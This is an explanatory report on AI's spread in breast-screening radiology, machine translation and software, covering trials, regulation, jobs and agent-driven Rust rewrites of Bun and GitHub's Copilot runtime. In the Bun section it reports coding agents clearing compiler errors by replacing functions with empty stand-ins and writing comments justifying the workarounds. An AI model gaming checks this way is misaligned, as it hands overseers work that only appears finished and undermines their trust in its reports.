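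More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never would. The DCIS rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, will help show how much the women benefited, but requires two to three years of follow-up.

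The study's counts are more useful for judging software that works alone. The safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that both readers might otherwise have missed, while radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues used these counts to simulate a programme in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. In the simulation, detection stayed 16.7% above the control group, recalls fell by 15%, and readings by 56.7%.

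This simulation probably understates how many cancers would be missed. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but a gap in this direction would be expected if a "normal" tag makes readers less watchful. The unread examinations would have contained about 1.2% of all detected cancers at the AI group's rate and 2.1% at the control group's. Those shares would be roughly 230 to 400 women a year at the number of cancers that English screening now finds.

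In PRAIM, the safety net caught about ten cancers for each one in the tagged examinations. But tagging and the safety net are separate functions, so a programme could use the safety net and still have a reader check every image. The case for removing the reader depends on the time it would free.

### Permission to work alone

Vara's new certification covers organised screening and excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. The software is a Class IIb device, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

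PRAIM is the main published evidence behind the certificate, but as The Next Web pointed out, it tested a different mode of use. Its radiologists used AI support within the German double-reading system, and the mode Europe has now approved appeared only in the simulation. The simulation also cannot count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but these matter less for the comparison because the present system misses them too.

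Vara attributes the certification mainly to ATMON, a system that monitors the AI at each site. ATMON tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the daily pattern of the software's results, and the site's rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. People therefore oversee the AI without reviewing every case. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. According to The Next Web, that requirement applies to medical devices only from August 2028.

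Some of ATMON's signals would reveal a fault much faster than others. If a new X-ray machine shifts the software's scores, the change should show up within days. Cancers that the software wrongly clears are harder to notice because nobody looks at those images. The middle-sized site in PRAIM screened about 24,000 women a year and, at the study's average rate, would find about 150 cancers. Chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about 12 a year. If the software began to miss one cancer in ten, the count would fall by 15, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images would give an earlier warning, but the sample would need to be large because only one in several thousand images would show a cancer.

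Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode at once. England is still testing arrangements in which a radiologist reads each image. Its trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and last three years. The trial will include about 660,000 women at 30 centres, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH*.

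According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, EDITH compares current double reading with using AI to replace the second reader and with using AI for triage. The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all women attending on a given day have their images read the same way. Zhang (2026) reports for Xinhua, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that at least one radiologist will read every image. EDITH will therefore provide evidence on going from two human readers to one, but not on removing the last reader.

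### Does AI save time only when a human reading disappears?

Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Eisemann and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps radiologists use their time better. It is weak evidence that AI saves time, because the study could not measure reading times without the AI, and normal images are quicker to read anyway. In a controlled experiment that *ESR Essentials* cites, radiologists were slightly more accurate with AI support but took about as long, 149 seconds a case with it and 146 without.

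Large reductions in radiologists' workload come from removing readings. The table applies simple arithmetic to the arrangements above, using the 57% of examinations that the software tagged normal in PRAIM. It leaves out the meetings in which radiologists discuss doubtful cases.

| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 women | Does a person read every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 200 | Yes |
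| MASAI's rule | about 110 | Yes |
| AI as the second reader | 100 | Yes |
| AI clears 57%, two people read the rest | about 87 | No |
| AI clears 57%, one person reads the rest | about 43 | No |

In a double-reading programme, AI can remove at most half of the readings if one person still reads every image. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. Its authors propose triage that could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. A cut that large would leave many women's images with no human reader.

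At PRAIM's average reading times, the 57% of examinations that the software tagged normal take up only about 43% of reading time, because they are quicker to read. But radiologists in the AI group read about 7,700 of these examinations for each cancer they found, which comes to roughly 84 hours for one reader, compared with a little over an hour per cancer among the other examinations. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably ask whether those 84 hours would save more lives in a clinic that diagnoses women with symptoms.

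AI could also save time by drafting reports, which is the nearest thing in radiology to an AI chain. The software finds the abnormalities, describes them and writes the text, and the radiologist checks the result. The American College of Radiology (2026) takes part in a project in which radiologists judge draft reports from both general-purpose AI and systems built for radiology. Some hospitals already use such drafts. At Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Illinois, radiologists took about 160 seconds to complete an X-ray report from an AI draft and 189 seconds without one (Huang et al., 2025). Joining several steps therefore saved about 15% of the time, far less than the saving in MASAI from removing one reading for most women. The radiologist who signs the draft still has to look at the image, so checking a draft takes nearly as long as writing the report without one.

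### Why the United States is different

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can eliminate a human reading only by replacing the sole reader. US rules and payments both discourage that.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises radiology software largely by function. Marking, grading and triage each have their own device type, as does software that both marks and grades. Most products reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices by this route in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

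In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to loosen this system. Under its proposal, a firm with an earlier clearance could have launched certain new products without another review if it monitored them after sale and trained their users. According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that manufacturers often offer American hospitals only a narrow part of what they sell in Europe. The proposal still kept some functions separate, since a clearance for triage would not have covered software that marks or grades.

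The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, saying that success with one device does not show that a firm can build the next one well. Over several years, the agency had put every application under one of these product codes on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of those applicants already had a clearance. The agency also said that testing software that finds a lesion differs from testing software that grades one.

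In its refusal, the FDA also rejected the petition's argument that radiologists would readily notice if the software went wrong. It said that a radiologist often cannot know at the time whether the software is right about a particular patient. For example, it may take a biopsy to tell whether a suspicious mark on a screening mammogram is cancer. The agency's objection applies to supervised AI as much as to AI that works alone, and it contradicts the assumption in Demirer and colleagues' model that a check catches every error.

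The radiologists' societies have taken a similar position. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that autonomous AI "should not be implemented at this time", as AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports. The college's 2026 comments on the petition describe such software as augmenting expert judgement, not replacing it. Radiologists have an obvious financial interest in that position, but the college also raises a practical concern that does not depend on it. American practices get no dedicated payment for testing and monitoring AI, so lighter review before sale would shift work to clinics, and small ones may be unable to do it.

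Payment is a further obstacle. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays the professional fee for reading a scan when a physician has interpreted it and filed a signed report. A hospital that let AI report normal scans alone would save radiologists' time but lose the fee.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that their average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, with a record 1,208 training places and vacancy rates at an all-time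 high. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warned that EDITH would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

According to Semafor, working with AI made radiologists more effective, which increased demand for them. The evidence on time savings gives this little support, at least in the United States, where AI has removed few readings from radiologists' work. Rising demand for scans is a simpler explanation. Hinton's forecast also conflated matching radiologists' performance with replacing them. Software now matches radiologists at some narrow tasks, but a hospital can employ fewer of them only if it accepts the software's reading without a radiologist's review.

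High pay and unfilled posts also make that step more attractive. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" in some circumstances once the rules allow it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful in a talk that AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covered. The growth in radiologists' jobs so far is poor evidence about the next ten years, because it reflects a shortage that is Vara and Katz's main argument for removing readers.

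### How the three claims fare

AI did enter breast imaging through a single subtask, marking regions for a person to check, and it did only that for years before anyone let it do more. Sellers of the early tools had no alternative because the software was not good enough to work alone.

So far, AI in radiology has mostly not expanded from one step of the work to the next. Software now sorts, marks and grades the same mammogram, which is more than it did in 2005. But these tasks are all parts of a single reading, and the large reduction in workload in the MASAI trial came from having fewer people do that reading. Drafting reports would be a new step, but it is recent and saves little time while a radiologist must still examine the image. American regulators also clear each function separately, which slows any attempt to combine steps.

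Europe has permitted AI to handle some chest X-rays with no person involved since 2022, and some mammograms since 2026, but national breast screening programmes do not yet work this way. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04), although radiologists still discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone. Even so, England is running a three-year trial in which a person reads every image. If programmes adopt Vara's mode, they will have reached unsupervised work by giving AI selected cases to handle alone, though it will do little beyond reading the images.

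## Has machine translation moved past human editing?

Translation is a different test of the common account than radiology, because anyone with a text can use machine output without asking a professional. European translators say they use machine translation on about half of their paid projects, and they usually correct the result. Outside paid translation, readers, companies and public offices rely on output that no translator has seen. They started doing so years before correcting machine drafts became ordinary professional work.

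### How a text passes through the software

Translation software divides a document into segments, usually sentences, and looks up each one in a translation memory, a database of segments that people have translated before. If it finds an exact match, it reuses the old translation. Someone has to adapt near matches, called fuzzy matches, such as a sentence that differs only in a date. A machine translation system drafts the rest. These systems improved markedly around 2016, when neural networks began to replace older statistical methods. A translator told Michigan Public (2024) that the profession has worked AI into its routines since then.

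A translator then corrects the draft in a step called post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader and leaves clumsy phrasing alone. Full post-editing aims for the quality a client would expect from a human translation. Either way, drafting is an augmented step, because a person checks each segment before the text goes out.

Quality estimation can remove some of those checks. A program predicts how good a machine translation is without a human translation to compare it with, and the firm sends a translator only the segments that score badly, which is case selection applied to sentences. In a diagram for clients, the translation company Lionbridge puts this kind of evaluation step between the AI draft and the human correction.

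Recent systems go further and join several steps. EAMT's *Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation* (2026), a collection of abstracts, includes a platform by Di Rosa and Peszynski in which language models translate a text, rate the translation, edit it and rate it again. On an industrial benchmark, 70–98% of segments were ready to publish without human editing. Another system in the collection combines the votes of several language models on whether a translation contains a major or critical error. The combined vote did at least as well as the best single model in nearly every test.

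The sorting is harder than these results suggest. Zaikis and colleagues, also at EAMT, tried a method that needs little computing and compares numerical representations of the meaning of the original and the translation. Nearly all translations scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1, because even a poor one keeps most of the meaning. The score would rank a good translation above a bad one only about 63% of the time, and adding simple features of the text raised this to 75%. Larger models do better, but the difficulty is general, because a sentence that tells a patient to take a tablet every four hours shares almost all its meaning with one that says every fourteen.

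Some errors also span several sentences. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon tested automatic quality measures on three language pairs and found that none really captured the coherence of a whole document. In a witness statement, a translated sentence can be correct on its own but use "he" to refer to the wrong man. A translator who sees only the low-scoring segments would have little chance of noticing the error.

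Most small firms do not yet sort segments this way. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, 16% of language companies said they used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% a year earlier, although the average company in the sample was also smaller.

### What "more than half" counts

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) is the usual source for how widely machine translation is used. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports the survey's figures as over 30% of professional translation work in 2023, 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025. These are shares of projects in which respondents say they use machine translation, so they don't distinguish translators who edit a complete machine draft from those who consult the machine about a few sentences.

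The numbers are also respondents' own estimates, which ELIS Research warns are "not objective and verifiable". The 2025 edition had 1,322 participants, mostly freelancers, students and small European companies. Few large international firms, which probably automate more, took part.

Surveys of post-editing itself give much lower figures. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports results from a British survey by Sakamoto and colleagues and one by the French translators' society, the Société française des traducteurs. The table compares them with the ELIS figures and an older figure that Lesznyák cites from the industry group TAUS.

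| Survey | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| TAUS, 2014 | Respondents who used machine translation at all | 39% |
| ELIS, 2025 | Companies' projects that use machine translation | 50% |
| ELIS, 2025 | Freelancers' projects that use machine translation | 54% |
| ELIS, 2025 | Freelancers' projects that the client has already machine-translated | 24% |
| British survey, 2025 | Average share of a translator's work that is post-editing | 23.5% |
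| French survey, 2022 | Post-editing's share of business, among translators who accept it | about 20% |

The surveys cover different people, so comparisons between them are rough. They suggest that in 2025 machine translation was used in about half of professional translation work, while formal post-editing made up perhaps a quarter.

Translators themselves account for much of the recent growth in machine translation. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of projects that clients had already machine-translated stayed at 24%, while the share of freelancers who used machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58% to 69%. The share who did so in at least half of their projects rose from 16% to 29%. This fits well with the claim that AI enters one subtask at a time, since professionals were choosing a tool for one step and keeping control of the result.

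The organisers presented the next edition in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026 Results* (2026). Bowker and Rodrigues cite that edition's findings that work for entertainment, arts and culture has increased and that reluctance to supervise trainees is growing. In their own survey of Quebec translators in late 2025, more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said they were thinking of it.

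### Translation with no translator

Free machine translation reached the public in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, and Google Translate followed in 2006. The output was rough, but people read it without a professional checking it first. Editing machine drafts became common in the translation industry later. Even in 2014, fewer than four in ten respondents to the TAUS survey used machine translation in their work.

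Most of what these early users read was probably web pages that nobody would have paid to translate, so the machine replaced no human work there. But some of the later output did replace paid translation. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelancing platform, used the launch of Google's neural system as a natural experiment. Translation jobs fell considerably for the languages the new system covered, and the drop was larger for standardised texts than for creative ones. The study cannot show what clients did instead, and some may have asked a bilingual colleague to tidy the output.

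Evidence conflicts on how many businesses now publish unedited machine translations. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* cites accounts of more companies dropping the editing stage because they are satisfied with machine output. Yet in RWS's *Five ways AI reshaped the translation industry in 2025*, 90% to 98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models still did some post-editing. RWS sells translation services that include human review, and "some" could mean editing only a small sample of the text. Both accounts could be true if firms edit contracts and marketing but publish product listings unedited.

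Public bodies have done the same with less deliberation. For an EAMT paper, Orrego-Carmona, Ghosh and Valdez surveyed charities, community groups and local authorities in the West Midlands of England. Staff widely and informally used machine translation, mainly Google Translate, and their organisations rarely had a policy on it. Local government staff named the widest range of risks, including legal and medical ones, but this had not led to more rules. In a Finnish survey by Ilkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen, about half of the responding public-service employees used automatic translation at least weekly, sometimes in dealings with the public. Neither survey shows how common this is nationally.

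Breast-screening software needed certification before it could clear an image alone, but in these offices an employee who often cannot read the target language decides which texts to leave to the machine, and nobody records how often the translations are wrong.

### Jobs and pay

If unchecked machine translation replaces paid work, translators' employment should suffer most where people use it most. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) tested this by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States, where use of Google Translate varied after it became an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where adoption was higher.

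That comparison alone could mislead, because places where many people use Google Translate may differ in other ways that affect translators, such as how many immigrants live there. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences how much a place uses the app but should not otherwise be connected to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo regressions, which look for the effect where none should exist. Both methods supported the result. Demand for foreign-language skills also fell in all the languages they studied, including Spanish and Chinese.

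In a piece for Convoco, Frey estimates that machine translation kept employers from creating about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew for part of that period. Michigan Public cites official figures showing that the number of US translators and interpreters rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, but the Financial Times found that growth nearly stopped around 2010. The newspaper's data leave out freelancers, which may partly explain the difference.

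The slowdown began when Google Translate still used statistical methods and made frequent mistakes, several years before neural systems made post-editing attractive to most agencies. Unedited output from this weaker tool seems to have replaced some human translation before post-editing became widespread.

Conditions for translators have since worsened. According to the Financial Times, their share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has for the first time been consistently below the economy-wide average. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, though general weakness in online freelancing may explain some of that fall.

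Post-editing rates show how much agencies expect to pay for a human to check machine translation. A Czech subtitler told the newspaper that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, described cuts of about 50% in per-word rates. To earn the same hourly income, the subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast and the other translator about twice as fast.

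Some translators say that checking a machine draft properly saves no time. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the translator has to read the original and the draft together and question both. If so, the chaining model gives no reason to automate the step on its own, but the model leaves out who bears the cost. An agency that pays by the word or the minute saves money as soon as it cuts the rate, while the freelancer either spends the extra time or checks less carefully.

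Pay also affects who does the checking. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people take the work. In the French survey of 2022, 57% said they turned it down because it was dull or badly paid. But some of the 110 European translators whom Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026) interviewed for *You Sneak the Human Back in* treated post-editing as a chance to exercise judgement and creative control. They need time to do this, and lower rates leave them less of it.

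### Medical, legal and asylum texts

American health-care law requires human review of some machine translations, although market pressure is weakening that check. Under the federal regulation on the eCFR website, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule covers virtually every organisation in the health-care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2024). Slator, a trade publication, reported that an earlier version accepted automated translation of written documents only if a qualified translator had reviewed and corrected it.

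The requirement depends on the provider recognising that a text is critical, and the clause does not specify how thorough the review must be. A translator who skims 50 discharge leaflets in an hour may satisfy the clause's wording.

Some legal documents need a similar check. In a 2023 article quoted by Chemjobber (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee described a Spanish–English legal translator whose documents sometimes go to courts and government agencies that require an expert human to sign off. Chemjobber also describes using Google to translate a Chinese patent. The translation was mostly adequate, but finding the key detail took a character-by-character search.

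Even recent models have trouble with legal terms. In a paper at EAMT, Di Natale and colleagues tested how well models translate Italian legal texts into the German of South Tyrol, where local law has its own vocabulary. The best reasoning models struggled to find the right terms without an external list.

The weakest results come from languages with little training text, which many asylum seekers speak. De Wilde and colleagues put a multilingual notification tool into seven Belgian reception centres. Quality differed greatly between languages, and the evaluators judged the output in Tigrinya, spoken mainly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, too poor to use. A system can therefore have a respectable average score while the residents with the fewest other ways to understand a notice get the worst translation.

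Large public institutions use machine translation as a tool for professional translators. All 24 language versions of a European Union law are equally binding, so an error in any version is an error in the law. Researchers working on the European Parliament's texts trained an open model on legislation, and it beat a leading general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in automatic tests. They present it as support for language professionals. Translators for the Canadian Parliament have had an optional machine translation system since 2023 and decide for themselves when to edit its drafts. Even so, Bowker and Rodrigues report that Canada's federal Translation Bureau plans to lay off 25% of its workforce by 2030.

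### Errors that survive the edit

A rule that requires review protects people only if reviewers find the mistakes. In an EAMT paper, Mihalache and Varela Salinas examined a German text on inflation that ChatGPT had translated into Spanish and 20 translation students had then edited. Of the 132 instances they classified, about 51% were errors from ChatGPT, 21% were errors the students had introduced, and 28% were acceptable rewordings. The students were therefore responsible for roughly three in ten of the errors. They tended to trust fluent sentences whose meaning was subtly wrong, a form of automation bias, and to rewrite sentences that were already fine. Terminology was the most common problem.

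More natural output may make this worse. Scourneau and De Faria Pires had master's students edit machine translations of a British editorial into French. One draft followed the structure of the English closely, and the other, produced with a different prompt, was more idiomatic. Students who worked from the idiomatic draft made fewer edits, left more of the machine's errors uncorrected and made fewer successful corrections. Awkward phrasing seems to have prompted the others to check more carefully. If professionals respond in the same way, a better system could make fewer errors but editors could miss a larger share of them.

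Both studies involved students working on short texts, and experience probably helps. But van Tellingen and colleagues gave professional English–Dutch translators highlights of likely errors and, in some conditions, suggested corrections. The translators liked the suggestions, but none of the conditions made them faster or improved their translations.

### Entry, growth and unsupervised work

AI entered professional translation one subtask at a time, but this isn't true of translation as a whole. Professional translators, often by choice, began using machines for the drafting step and checked the output. But the public had free, unchecked machine translation more than a decade before most professionals worked with machine drafts, and American employment data suggest that this was already displacing paid work.

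The evidence is mixed on whether AI now does more steps between human checks. It does on some new platforms, which draft, rate and edit a text before a person sees it. But the strongest figures for these platforms come from benchmarks, and in ordinary post-editing a translator still goes through the text sentence by sentence.

Machine translation already works without human editing on a large amount of text, and has done so for longer than AI in radiology. It does not where a law or a court requires a human signature. Whether a human must check a translation depends as much on who is sending it as on how dangerous a mistake would be. A US hospital needs a qualified translator to review machine-translated discharge instructions, while a council officer in the West Midlands whose employer has no policy can paste a letter about someone's housing into Google Translate and send the result.

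## How did AI go from completing code to writing whole programs?

In 2021 the best-known AI tool for programmers suggested how to finish the line they were typing. In May 2026 AI agents rewrote a program of about 535,000 lines in 11 days while one engineer supervised. Software has followed the common account more closely than radiology or translation have. AI began with one small step that a person checked, then took on more and more steps between checks. People still make some decisions, including whether to put the finished code into use.

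### From a line to a whole program

To change a program, a programmer works out what to change, finds the relevant code, writes new code, runs it and corrects what fails. The programmer then submits the changes as a pull request, which colleagues read and either merge into the program or send back. AI tools took over these steps roughly in the order below, although programmers still use the older tools.

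| Stage | From about | Step that AI took over | What a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 2021 | Typing routine code | Each suggestion |
| Chat | 2022 | Drafting whole functions | Each block of code |
| Editing across files | 2024 | Finding every place that a change affects | Each set of edits |
| Agents | 2025 | Running the code and fixing errors | Each pull request |
| Teams of agents | 2026 | Reviewing most of the changes | The plan, the tests and the finished program |

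GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, released a preview of its Copilot tool in June 2021. Copilot predicted the next few words or lines, and the programmer either pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. Reading a suggested line usually takes much less time than writing it, and under that condition the chaining model predicts that a firm will start with a single step.

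Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a whole function on request, but the programmer still had to copy the code into the program and run it. Chat also let people who could not read code get programs, so some began using AI-written code without checking it, as had happened with free machine translation. In software, though, professionals had already been using AI under close supervision for more than a year.

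Unlike a chat assistant, an agent works in a loop. It plans a change, edits the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Microsoft says GitHub's agent, which works on its own copy of the code and submits a pull request, became available in May 2025. By February 2026 it also reviewed its own changes and scanned them for security faults, according to GitHub's *From idea to pull request* (2026). Review by a colleague had been the main check on a programmer's work, and agents were now doing part of that review.

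AI tools then took on larger projects. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a developer who had used two AI tools to translate part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to another programming language, Rust. The work produced about 25,000 lines of code in two weeks. The developer chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Three months later, another project produced roughly 50 times as many lines a day.

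### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

That project was Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

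*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Sumner read the guide and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the new code but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong.

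At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. None of the code ran at first, and the agents divided up and fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. They then worked through Bun's existing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code disrupted one another's work, so Sumner barred them from the commands responsible. Later, when functions would not compile, some agents replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

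The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the rewrite, and says Bun would never have spent that year on it.

Before Sumner merged the new version, it passed every test on all six platforms Bun supports, with no test skipped or deleted. Even so, it introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults the old version did not have. In one, a line of code both checked a result and did some necessary work. Rust drops such checks from the version users run, so that version skipped the work, while the developers' version behaved correctly. In another, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded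 the new limit.

The agent that wrote the placeholder, the reviewing agents and more than a million automatic checks all failed to catch it, although the comment beside it described the problem. Reviewing agents that run on the same model as the author may well miss the same errors, which would make two of them a weaker safeguard than two independent people. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, but Sumner published that count less than two months after the merge and before the official release, so it is probably incomplete. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one.

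Outsiders can confirm some of this. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's public history, describes how the agents first checked that each of 96 components compiled, then changed their method of checking as the code grew. Willison looked inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing evidence that it now runs on the Rust version.

### GitHub: one component at a time

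GitHub's rewrite of the Copilot runtime was larger and organised differently. The runtime is the software that runs Copilot's agents, manages their tools and calls the AI models. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which took about 14 and a half weeks (Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*).

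*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI use cost around $120,000 and that Toub spent roughly three weeks of working time. The AI cost comes to about 15 cents a line. These figures leave out the time of the colleagues who helped. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

Bun's agents translated all the code before any of it ran. GitHub replaced one component at a time, so the old and new code worked side by side, and the team shipped 135 releases along the way. A fault in a component could therefore show up in use before the agents had built much on top of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review.

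Toub also divided the work among agents. For one part of the runtime, 15 sessions each worked on their own copy of the code (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). Other engineers reviewed changes, helped with builds and wrote the bindings, the code that lets programs in other languages use the runtime. For this reason, Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls the popular story of one engineer and $120,000 true only "in a narrow sense."

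In both projects, people decided a rewrite was worth doing, chose the new language, set how closely the new code should follow the old and defined what counted as finished. Someone also had to notice when the agents followed an instruction literally but defeated its purpose, as when Bun's agents removed the compiler errors by emptying the functions.

### Why software went furthest

AI went from completing code to writing whole programs mainly because programmers had built automatic checks long before AI could use them. A test runs a piece of the program and compares the result with the right answer. Bun's tests make nearly 1.4 million of these comparisons on a single platform, without needing human attention. An agent can therefore fail many times without causing anyone much trouble, and in the chaining model, it is then better to let AI run many steps between human checks.

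Bun's tests were also in TypeScript, a different language from the program itself, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Rewrites suit agents particularly well because the old program already shows what the new one should do, whereas nobody can test whether a new product should have a certain button. Ladybird's developer used a stricter check, requiring the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

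Agents can also build software from scratch. OpenAI describes a product that started with no human-written code and grew to about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the agents. Someone still had to decide what the product should do, and tests can only check whether the software follows decisions already made.

Mistakes in code are also unusually easy to reverse. Programmers keep every earlier version, so a team can withdraw a bad change in minutes. It can also release a new version to a few volunteers before everyone else, as Bun did by offering the Rust version as a preview. A radiology service can't reverse its mistakes this way, because withdrawing faulty software doesn't undo the harm to a woman whose cancer grew for months after the software missed it.

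Finally, the steps before and after writing code are digital too. An agent can read the request, search the files, run the program and submit the change on one computer, with no clinic visit or paper form in between.

Another explanation is that AI companies employ many programmers, who build the tools and use them every day. They notice faults quickly, and they can redesign their own jobs without approval from an outside institution such as a hospital. Because the same people build and use the tools, much of the evidence on coding agents comes from the companies that sell them.

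### Reading becomes the slow step

Agents write code far faster than people can read it. In the Bun port, they added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days. If an engineer can carefully review 400 lines an hour, reading those lines would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner did not try to read all the code, but read a lot of it side by side with the original and checked that the reviewing agents were following the guides and catching real differences between the two versions. This put Sumner "on the loop", supervising the process rather than approving each change. Jovanović likewise says that nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new runtime. Even if Toub had spent all three weeks reading at the same assumed pace, he would have covered about 6% of them.

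OpenAI's project shows the same pressure in ordinary development. Its three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, for a product of about a million lines. At an average of some 670 lines per pull request, each engineer would need nearly six hours a day to read everything at 400 lines an hour. That is possible, but it would leave little time to direct the agents. Agents wrote close to 100% of the code in all three projects, but people's involvement differed a good deal, so the share of code that agents write is a poor measure of how far automation has gone.

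Companies can respond by reading faster, merging less, or checking something other than the code. The new tools encourage the third option. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on to Claude Code for modernising old programs. A person approves the plan before any rewriting starts. After the rewrite, the software runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It also plants defects in the new code to see whether the tests catch them.

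Passing tests proves little if they check the wrong things, and planting defects is a good way to address this weakness. If the tests catch 95 of 100 planted defects, the reviewer has at least a rough idea of how many real ones get through. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the same AI invents the defects and is unlikely to invent kinds it doesn't recognise as defects.

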